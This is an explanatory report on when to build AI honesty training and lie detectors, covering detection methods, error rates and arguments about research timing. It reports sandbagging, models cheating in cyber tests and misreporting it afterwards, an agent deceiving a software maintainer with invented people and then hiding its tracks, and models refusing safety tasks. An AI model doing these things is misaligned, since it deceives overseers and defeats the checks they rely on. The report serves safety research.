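# When to develop AI honesty training and lie detection: before dangerous capabilities arrive, or after

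## What AI honesty research is and what the timing question asks

AI honesty research is the part of AI safety that studies whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, say what they believe. Researchers also try to make models do so and to detect when they don't. Developers learn a good deal about a model by asking it questions, such as whether it broke a rule during a task, whether it knows of a flaw in the code it just wrote, or whether training gave it a goal that nobody intended. The answers are much less useful if the model may be lying, and for some of these questions nobody has a known correct answer to compare them with.

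*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a hypothetical "truth serum" that turns any model into an honest copy of itself. A developer could release the honest copy, question it to audit the original, or use its judgements to grade the original during training. No such serum exists, and people who agree that it would be worth having can still disagree about whether to look for it with today's models or wait for more capable ones.

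### Lies, mistakes and deception

In most of this research, a lie is a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. Suppose a user tells a chatbot to answer incorrectly and then asks for the capital of France, and the chatbot answers Toronto. Wang and colleagues point out that this is a lie by that definition, even though the chatbot probably didn't intend to mislead anyone. Everyday usage is narrower, as is the definition in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which also requires an intent to make the listener believe the statement. Wang and colleagues left intent out so that their definition would cover exactly those falsehoods that someone could in principle detect by examining the model alone, without knowing the subject. That matters most when the model knows more than the people checking it.

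Honesty is saying what one believes, while accuracy is believing what is true. A chatbot that skipped half of a long document, and says so when the user asks, is honest. One that names a former president as the current one because its training data predates the election is honest but inaccurate. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, note that a statement a model believes to be false can turn out to be true. If a chatbot wrongly believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says Canberra to mislead the user, it has lied but given the right answer. Ren and colleagues object that many supposed tests of honesty instead test knowledge, on which larger models do better. Across 27 models, they found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60).

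Strategic deception is more worrying. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defines it as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. In one of its examples, OpenAI's GPT-4 told a hired worker during a test that it was a person with impaired vision so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. A model can also deceive strategically by telling carefully chosen truths, whereas the Toronto case involved a lie but no deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025), from Google DeepMind, concentrates on strategic deception because a model that deceives in pursuit of a goal may also try to defeat the tests that would expose it.

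All of this depends on what a model "believes", a word that is awkward to apply to a program, so researchers use working criteria. Ren and colleagues ask a model about the same fact three times with no pressure to lie, add indirect questions where the answer is yes or no, and treat a consistent answer as the belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence: the fact appears in the conversation, for instance in a search result; the model states it once the pressure to lie is gone; or the model could not have done well in training without learning it. Role-play makes all these criteria harder to apply. A model playing a flat-earther will deny that the Earth is round, and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count the denial as a lie because it contradicts what the model says in its ordinary role as an assistant. They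 do this for safety reasons, since the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a character.

### Honesty training

Honesty training changes the model. The most common form is fine-tuning, in which developers show a model examples of the behaviour they want and adjust its internal parameters to produce similar behaviour. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, wrote 385 school-level questions and paired each with one right and one wrong answer, which made 770 short dialogues. In each dialogue, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model either confirms it or admits that it was false. The team hoped that training a model to admit small factual errors would also make it honest about larger matters, so they tested it on long tasks in which it was instructed to hide an objective. Wang and colleagues used more direct examples of deception.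 In one, a chatbot for motorists, instructed to play down dangerous faults, tells a driver that grinding brakes are normal, then admits the deception when the driver asks about it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different method, in which the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards the report only for honesty, and admissions in it do not lower the reward for the main answer.

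### Lie detection

Lie detection checks a model's statements for lies without changing the model. The evidence can come from the model's answers to follow-up questions, the probabilities it assigns to its answers, its internal states, or its written reasoning.

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed that a chatbot's answers to follow-up questions can reveal whether it lied. Suppose a chatbot claims that the Eiffel Tower is in London. The detector asks it a fixed set of 48 yes-or-no questions, some about lying, some factual and some close to nonsense, but none about the Eiffel Tower. After each question, it resets the conversation to the suspected lie so that one answer cannot influence the next. A simple statistical formula, fitted beforehand on known lies and truths, then uses the 48 answers to estimate the probability that the claim was a lie. This method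 doesn't require the tower's true location. A more direct version asks the model whether it lied, or quotes the statement back and asks whether it is false.

However, a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how probable the model found that answer. A language model computes a probability for every candidate word before it produces one, so a "no" at 99% and a "no" at 55% look identical to a user who can't see the probabilities. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, used these probabilities in the follow-up method. They recorded the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 questions, and fitted the formula to those differences.

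Activation probes try to detect lying from a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it passes through dozens of layers as it processes text. To build a probe, researchers run many honest and lying statements through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer, and fit a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The simplest classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give a score. Cooney and colleagues built a probe that reads the activations at the moment the model answers "did you lie in the last message?". Hollinsworth and colleagues use larger classifiers that take in six layers and many words at once. The Deception Team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, argues in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that probes are appealing because a model that keeps up a consistent false story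 probably has to represent the truth somewhere to conceal it. But a probe may pick up something that merely accompanied lying in its training examples, such as disobeying an instruction.

The remaining approach has a second model read the first one's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. In Cooney and colleagues' work, this judge model reads the reasoning and the answer, then rates its confidence from 0 to 10 that the answer is a lie. A score of 8 or more counts as a detection. The approach works only while models reason in readable text, and only if the judge is trustworthy.

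Honesty training and lie detection can each help improve the other. A model trained for honesty can judge the original model's statements, and a good detector could in principle supply the reward for training.

Testing a lie detector requires ground truth, meaning reliable labels for which statements are lies. Researchers mostly create the lies themselves, either by instructing a model to lie (prompted lying) or by fine-tuning it to lie (trained lying). Fine-tuning produces a model organism, which is a model given a deliberate fault so that others can study it. One model organism from Cooney and colleagues behaves as though its user is a woman, uses feminine forms when it translates into French, and claims to have no idea what sex the user is. Establishing whether such a model really believes what it conceals is harder than it sounds.

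### How to read a detector's score

Most detectors give each statement a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The true positive rate is the share of lies that set off the alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of honest statements that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. Balanced accuracy averages the detector's success on the two groups:

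balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + (1 − false positive rate)) / 2

A detector that catches 75% of lies with 1% false alarms has a balanced accuracy of (0.75 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.87. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. On both measures, 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common lies are. If 10 of 1,000 statements are lies, the detector just described flags about 7.5 of them, along with 1% of the 990 honest statements, or 9.9. Only 43% of its roughly 17 alarms are therefore correct. If half of the statements were lies, as in many laboratory tests, nearly 99% of the alarms would be correct. If only one statement in the thousand were a lie, 7% would be.

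These rates are not pessimistic. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the published code for a well-known probe and found that it caught 73.2% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, where the original paper had reported at least 96%. Even a detector with a high AUROC can miss most deception when few false positives are allowed. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of deception by AI agents under pressure, a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate. When Wang and colleagues ran their detectors over replies to ordinary requests, most of the detectors flagged around 5% of them. Some of the flagged replies did contain inaccuracies, so the team could not say what the right figure was.

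### The weak hope and the strong hope

How much this matters depends on what the detector is for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses. In the first, which they call the weak hope, a lie detector is one audit tool among many. It can be useful even if it detects misbehaviour in general rather than lying specifically, because people and other tools follow up on what it flags. For an auditor, checking seventeen flagged statements to find seven or eight lies would be much better than reading a thousand statements.

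The strong hope is that a detector can support claims about what a model believes with at least 95% confidence, such as that it does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer could then base part of a safety case on that claim. The detector in the example looks much worse by this standard. Suppose an auditor gives even odds that a model has a hidden goal, knows it and would deny it. If the model denies having the goal and the detector raises no alarm, the chance that the denial is a lie falls from 50% to about 20%. Bringing it down to 5% would take a detector that catches about 95% of lies, and good reason to think that it does so on this model and for this kind of lie.

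Cooney and colleagues see a case for targeting either a model's behaviour or its beliefs. People ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes, and a model might have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. But the most dangerous kind of misalignment may require a model to remain aware of its goal across many separate tasks. Evidence about its beliefs could then be more informative than a single bad action, which might have been a slip.

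### When to do the work

The timing question is whether to develop honesty training and lie detection before or after AI models gain dangerous capabilities. These are abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks, that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or misdirection. Developers try to define that point in advance with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said stronger safeguards must be in place. There are three possible positions on what to do about honesty before then.

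The first option is to develop honesty training and lie detection now and validate them on existing models. The FAR.AI team fears that a model could become deceptive, pass its safety tests by deceiving the testers, and then be deployed. A detector that works during testing would let developers find the deception, change the training and try again, whereas without one they might get only one attempt.

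The second option is to wait. Weaker models may not lie in the way that matters, a detector that works on them may fail on their successors, and later AI systems may be able to do the research faster than people can today. One of the main premises for waiting comes from Smith and colleagues, who describe a shortage of examples that anyone can confidently label as strategic deception. However, they call for more work on the problem, not for delay.

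The third option is to do some parts now and leave others for later. One way to divide the work is to collect honesty training data and build test settings today, but put off any claim as ambitious as the strong hope until there are models to check it on.

People can also mean different things by "now". Researching a method means building it, testing it and finding out where it fails. Relying on it means basing a decision on its results, such as releasing a model because a detector found no lie in its denials. Training with it means using it in the process that shapes the model. Honesty fine-tuning is already used in training, since Wang and colleagues say that theirs resembles existing practice at Anthropic. If training rewards answers that a detector passes, however, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn lies that the detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight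 in Preference Learning* (2026) puts a detector inside training and measures how much deception gets past it. Wang and colleagues did not test that use, and the FAR.AI team, though enthusiastic about building detectors, writes that the research is not ready for it.

The harm from being early depends on how a probe is used. If it turns out not to work on next year's models, the researchers who studied it lose some months of work. A developer who relies on it may release a model that should have stayed in the laboratory, and one who trains against it may end up with a model whose lies the probe no longer detects.

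## Does honesty matter before a model is dangerous?

The simplest argument for waiting is that a lie can do only as much harm as the liar has the power to cause, and weak models have little power. On this view, strict honesty requirements can wait until a model reaches some threshold of ability. Until then, developers can treat its lies like other product defects and fix the ones that customers notice.

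A developer who waits can still argue, without a lie detector, that its model is safe because of what the model is unable to do. If a model couldn't carry out a catastrophic attack even if it tried, nobody needs to know whether it would try. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, allows that the argument for safety may be "relatively simple and rely heavily on capability limitations" when sabotage by a misaligned model, one with goals its developer didn't intend, first becomes plausible.

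Safeguards also have drawbacks, and a developer that imposes them early accepts these before the harm they protect against can happen. At the 5% alarm rate that Wang and colleagues saw on ordinary replies, a chatbot service that sends ten million replies a day would have to handle 500,000 alarms a day. Safeguards may also make the product worse. At a workshop in February 2026, researchers asked how willing companies would be to release models that never lie, given what this might do to a model's personality (FAR.AI, *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*, 2026).

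Early honesty work can also delay a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November 2026 that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Barkha Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Many of the measures behind that delay concern security, not honesty, but any safeguard that holds up a model faces the same commercial pressure. Anthropic also argues in its policy that if one company pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. If so, a careful company can accept only limited delay, and should reserve it for models that could do real damage.

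Some evidence suggests that the worst dishonesty was still rare in models from about a year ago. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed cases. Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, often refused to engage with safety-relevant tasks, though a lab can at least see when a model refuses.

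### How developers tie safeguards to thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have built their safety frameworks around something like this argument. Anthropic (2026) describes its commitments as "if-then". For example, if a model knows enough biology to help make a weapon, then matching safeguards must be in place.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. Deception matters for the threshold on misaligned systems, but not for those on weapons, where the concern is malicious users and model theft. As the risk of sabotage becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects a safety case to combine restrictions on what models can access, tests showing that they can't carry out unnoticed sabotage, monitoring, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate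 or sabotage users.

The standard rises again at the threshold for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. By then, AI systems may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment, and Anthropic wants analysts to take seriously the possibility that these systems have manipulated key evidence.

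The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it must also do this during development, even if it never plans a release. The Critical rule bears more directly on honesty because outside customers can't misuse an unreleased model, which leaves theft, insiders and the model's own conduct as the dangers.

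OpenAI treats sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one can, as a "Research Category", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The company uses this label for emerging risks that it doesn't yet understand or measure well, unlike tracked categories such as cybersecurity. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, on the blog ailabwatch, welcomed the attention to misalignment inside the company but called the framework inadequate on that risk, partly because OpenAI doesn't specify how certain it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI later required GPT-6 Astra, one of its 2026 models, to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, according to the company's safety overview.

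Waiting makes sense only if the safeguards are ready when a model reaches the threshold. In the first version of its policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the current version, the most demanding measures are recommendations to the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following them alone. It does promise to delay as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but those conditions may never be met. Someone who accepted waiting in 2023 because of the promised pause has less reason to accept it now.

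### How a model could hide the crossing

A developer finds out whether a model has reached a threshold mostly by testing it. A model that sandbags can make itself look less capable than it is, which is a problem for the argument for waiting.

Suppose a developer raises the alarm when a model's measured ability comes within a margin *m* of the dangerous level, but the model hides an amount *s* of its true ability. The developer then raises the alarm when true ability reaches the dangerous level, minus *m*, plus *s*. If *s* is smaller than *m*, the alarm comes later than intended but before the model reaches the dangerous level. If *s* is larger, the model has already passed that level. The developer chooses *m* but can't work out *s* from the test, because the test measures only the ability the model shows.

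Even without sandbagging, developers have found the margin hard to establish. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in scale. In the October 2024 entry of its public record of policy changes, the company conceded that its techniques couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. A model closer to the threshold could change the result by hiding less of its ability.

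Arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm doesn't avoid the problem either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case that misalignment won't lead to catastrophe with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic says this part of its case could be wrong if the capabilities are stronger than it believes, or if models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that was good at acting unnoticed might also be good at hiding that ability during tests.

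*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes an earlier FAR.AI experiment in which investigators who could see only the models' outputs failed to identify which models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Those models were designed to sandbag, so the result shows that sandbagging can go undetected, not that ordinary models do it. FAR.AI also concedes that developers can reduce sandbagging without detecting any deception. Fine-tuning the model on correct answers that were kept out of the test tends to bring out an ability it was holding back.

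That concession narrows the objection considerably. A threshold defined by a skill with checkable answers, such as breaking into a computer, doesn't depend entirely on the model's honesty. But the remedy requires correct answers to train on, and the FAR.AI team doesn't know of an equivalent for tests of what a model is inclined to do. There is no set of correct answers for whether a model would sabotage its successor, for example. Honesty therefore matters most for the thresholds and safety cases that depend on a model's propensities, which are also the ones where Anthropic expects evidence about deception.

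### Cheating, and lies about ordinary work

The best recent evidence on how models behave in capability tests shows them trying to inflate their scores. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reviews cybersecurity tests in which a model must hack into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit what the model may attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or did something the rules prohibited, and used a second AI model to search the records for such cases. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

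All five models tried to cheat. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of its runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These are minimums because the monitoring model may have missed some attempts. Common methods included searching the internet for the solution, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the test software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert.

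AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but said it was allowed. These results don't measure how often models lie, because AISI says some of the answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Others are harder to excuse, because in some runs the model considered in its chain of thought whether a step would be cheating and then took it. The written reasoning often didn't help distinguish lies from mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the violation in 40% of its cases.

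Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, so it may trigger safeguards before it reaches the threshold for them. Sandbagging causes the opposite error. AISI notes that METR, an independent evaluator, found that cheating significantly affected its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who worries about premature safeguards should want models that report honestly how they got their scores.

Unreliable reports also do ordinary harm. A user who asks an agent to fix a program and is told that all the tests pass may not discover for weeks that the agent rewrote the tests. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, documented nearly 700 real-world cases of AI agents acting against their users' orders between October 2025 and March 2026, with a fivefold rise in reported misbehaviour, according to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*. Some of the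 rise may reflect more people using agents, and disobedience isn't always dishonesty. A defender of waiting can reply that companies already have good commercial reasons to fix such defects. That seems right for harms like these, and lost working hours don't justify safeguards that delay a frontier model.

The argument's assumption about power is its weaker point, because the harm a lie does depends on what the listener can do as well as what the liar can do. A model that can't break into a bank can still harm it by wrongly reporting that its new software is secure, because the bank may then put the software into use.

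Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how a system is used. A system qualifies if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. The company expects the first such systems to be models that AI developers use internally, which could manipulate how their successors are trained and the evidence about whether those successors are safe. If a fairly weak model checks a much stronger one for dangerous behaviour, a single lie could allow as much harm as the stronger model can cause. So before concluding that a model's lies are harmless, its developer has to check which decisions depend on its answers, even if the model scores low on a hacking test.

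### Whether the strongest models are still too weak

The argument for waiting also depends on models not yet being dangerous. In April 2026 that was at least arguable for cyberattacks. Claude Mythos Preview had just become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one.

By December, two models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the tests. The models had to take over the Windows systems in the network's research section by recovering an encoded form of the administrator's password. They started with no login credentials and no instructions beyond the goal. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older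 GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the network.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching it, and one important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation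 or evade a capable security team. He did think it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own, Help Net Security reports. The security company Irregular was more reserved about the earlier of the two models. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model could consistently exploit serious vulnerabilities, but that testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

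OpenAI had already announced on August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary. The Zero Energy result fits the second criterion fairly well, allowing for the simulated network and the head start.

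Neither OpenAI's warning nor the test result shows that a catastrophe is close. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and harm to one company's network is far smaller. The Critical level describes what a model can do without its safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to get around those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

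Much of the danger from AI models has little to do with honesty. If a criminal persuades a model to attack a hospital, the model may be entirely truthful with him. Lie detectors mostly don't help in such cases, though refusals and account bans do. Honesty becomes important when a model acts against the wishes of the people running it, or when they rely on its account of what it did.

That has now happened outside a simulation. In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it invented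 several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real, and a misconfigured prompt had made some of the tasks look impossible to complete legitimately. Still, a model with considerable hacking ability used strategic deception to pursue a goal.

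The argument for waiting holds that strict honesty requirements should begin when models become powerful enough to do serious damage. In cybersecurity the strongest models probably are, so the argument no longer justifies delay in their case. It still has force for small models with little access to anything important, but it provides no clear point at which to switch. OpenAI published its August warning the day after reaching its conclusion, based on a few days of test results. AISI, whose job is to notice such changes, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

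## When a year of research is worth most

Even if honesty matters only once a model is dangerous, researchers may have to start well before then, because methods take time to build and check. People who study existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or permanent collapse, have been asking for more than a decade whether a year of work on a future danger is worth more now or later.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

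The philosopher Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a danger is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take, so early work is more likely to prove misdirected or unnecessary than work done later. He imagines someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer. She may learn afterwards that AI wasn't the most serious risk, that she picked the wrong part of the problem, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved it anyway.

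Ord gives four considerations against this. Course setting means checking whether a field is heading in the wrong direction and redirecting it if so, which prevents more wasted effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in skill or organisation, such as a degree, which are worth more to someone with a whole career left to use them. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, and Ord thinks an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Serial depth matters when a job has stages that must happen in order, as with a skyscraper, where builders can't start the tenth floor until the ninth is up, however many builders there are.

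On balance he favoured general preparation first and specific research later. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done then had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later, while early work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much.

That may count less against building lie detectors early than it seems to, because Ord was thinking about a much longer wait. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading AI researchers in the group. So he was comparing work done 25 to 35 years ahead with work done close to the event. If relevance decayed at a steady annual rate, which Ord didn't claim, a tenfold loss over 30 years would come to about 7% a year, and work done two years early would keep about 86% of its value. AI methods surely become outdated faster than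 that now. If they lost half their relevance every year, work done two years early would keep a quarter of its value.

Ord also made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or which parts of it deserve attention. A fair amount of lie-detection research fits that description. When Cooney and colleagues found that a well-known probe catches fewer lies than its creators had reported, they gave other researchers a reason not to rely on the old figure, even though they didn't improve the probe. This is course setting, so someone who accepts Ord's "less than a tenth" can still want it done early. But the exception doesn't cover every early project. Yet another variation on the same probe, tested on the same prompted lies, probably wouldn't change the direction of anyone's research.

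### Preparing for an early deadline

Ord's account mostly leaves out uncertainty about when the deadline will fall. Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* that this uncertainty favours more specific research early on. Only people working now can prepare for a danger arriving soon, whereas many others will have time to prepare for it arriving late.

His argument depends on how the chance of success grows with effort. Suppose a problem might take anything from 10 researcher-years to 100,000, and its true difficulty is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range. Raising the total effort from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Raising it from 10,000 to 100,000 also adds 25 points, but costs a thousand times as much. In other words, the chance of success *P* rises with the logarithm of *r*, the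 total effort before the deadline:

P = k log r + constant, so dP/dr = k / r

The value of one extra unit of work is therefore proportional to 1/*r*. In the example, an extra researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points if the field does 100 researcher-years of work by the deadline, and about 0.011 points if it does 1,000.

Cotton-Barratt applied this to two cases: human-level AI arriving within 20 years (*S*, for soon) and arriving 20 to 70 years away (*L*, for later). He compared the value *v* of a little extra work aimed at each:

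v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here *p* is the probability of the case, *n* is how relevant today's work is to that case, allowing for nearsightedness, and *r* is the total effort before the deadline. The *r* terms are inverted because value is proportional to 1/*r*.

Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Cotton-Barratt worked, guessed each ratio. Multiplying the median guesses gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable as one aimed at late AI. This is mainly because they expected the late case to receive ten times as much work in total, which outweighed their view that early AI was less than a quarter as likely.

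That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total done so far by 1%, it will still be 1% higher at the deadline, whenever the deadline falls. With logarithmic returns, that 1% adds the same amount to the chance of success in either case. The value of an extra unit then depends on how large it is compared with the work already done, *h*:

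v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S) = 0.22 × 3 = 0.66

On this assumption, work on the late case is about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two calculations to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them.

The guesses also varied widely. Estimates of r(L)/r(S) ranged from 1.4 to 30, and putting those two figures into the first formula, with the other medians unchanged, gives about 0.5 and 9.9. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither case beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that the early one might deserve more attention than it was getting. He suspected that people neglected it partly because they feared embarrassment. If early AI has a 1% chance of happening, people who spend twenty years preparing for it have a 99% chance of looking as though they wasted their time.

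Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, agrees that early scenarios get less attention but objects that a later deadline leaves more time for money, researchers and understanding to accumulate. It also estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research became fully automated by 2035 than if it did so by 2027. Leaving aside how likely each scenario is, work on the early one would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30–50% more to do as much good.

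Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet that condition, because skilled people would be the scarcest resource if AI came soon. Donors probably do better aiming for the later date, when there would be more time to spend large sums well. For honesty research, this suggests that people who already know how to build and test detectors should work on them now, even if some of the field's money is better saved.

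### A worked example for honesty research

Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at an early deadline with work aimed at a late one. His reasoning can be adapted to honesty research, where the question is whether to do the same work now or later. The following illustration does this with figures invented for this report.

Suppose a team can spend a year on lie detection either now or when models are closer to having dangerous capabilities. Let *q* be the probability that developers need the method before the delayed work is finished. Let *a* be the relevance of work done now divided by the relevance of work done later. Let m_S and m_L be the value of a year of fully relevant work if the need comes early or late, respectively.

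Work done now helps in both cases, but at reduced relevance, so its expected value is a × (q·m_S + (1−q)·m_L). Delayed work is fully relevant but helps only if the need comes late, so its expected value is (1−q)·m_L. Early work wins if

a > (1−q)·m_L / (q·m_S + (1−q)·m_L)

If the field will have done five times as much research by a late deadline as by an early one, m_L is a fifth of m_S under the 1/*r* rule. The table gives the threshold that early work's relevance must exceed, both in that case and if extra work were equally valuable at either deadline.

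| Chance that the need comes first (q) | Bar for a, if m_S = 1 and m_L = 0.2 | Bar for a, if m_S = m_L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

If m_L is 0.2 and *a* is 0.1, Ord's figure, it makes sense to start now only if *q* is above about 0.64. The threshold drops to about 0.17 if today's work is half as relevant as later work (*a* = 0.5).

Several of the assumptions behind these figures are doubtful. For example, the formula uses one value of *a* for both cases, but today's work is probably more relevant to an early need, because the dangerous models would then resemble today's. Allowing for this difference strengthens the case for starting now. Even if today's work would be worthless for a late need, with *q* at 0.3 starting now is still the better choice if the work's relevance to an early need is above 0.47.

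The formula also treats the deadline as all or nothing. A detector that arrives six months after the first dangerous model is too late to help decide whether to release that model, but it may help with the next one, so the formula undervalues delayed work. This matters in cybersecurity, where the need has probably already arrived for the strongest models and *q* is close to 1 if the deadline is their release. The formula then implies starting immediately almost regardless of *a*, which is too simple when more capable models will follow. The formula also assumes that a year of labour produces the same amount of research whenever the team does it, which may be false if AI systems take over much of the work.

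Logarithmic returns are the assumption I'd be most wary of for ambitious uses of a detector.

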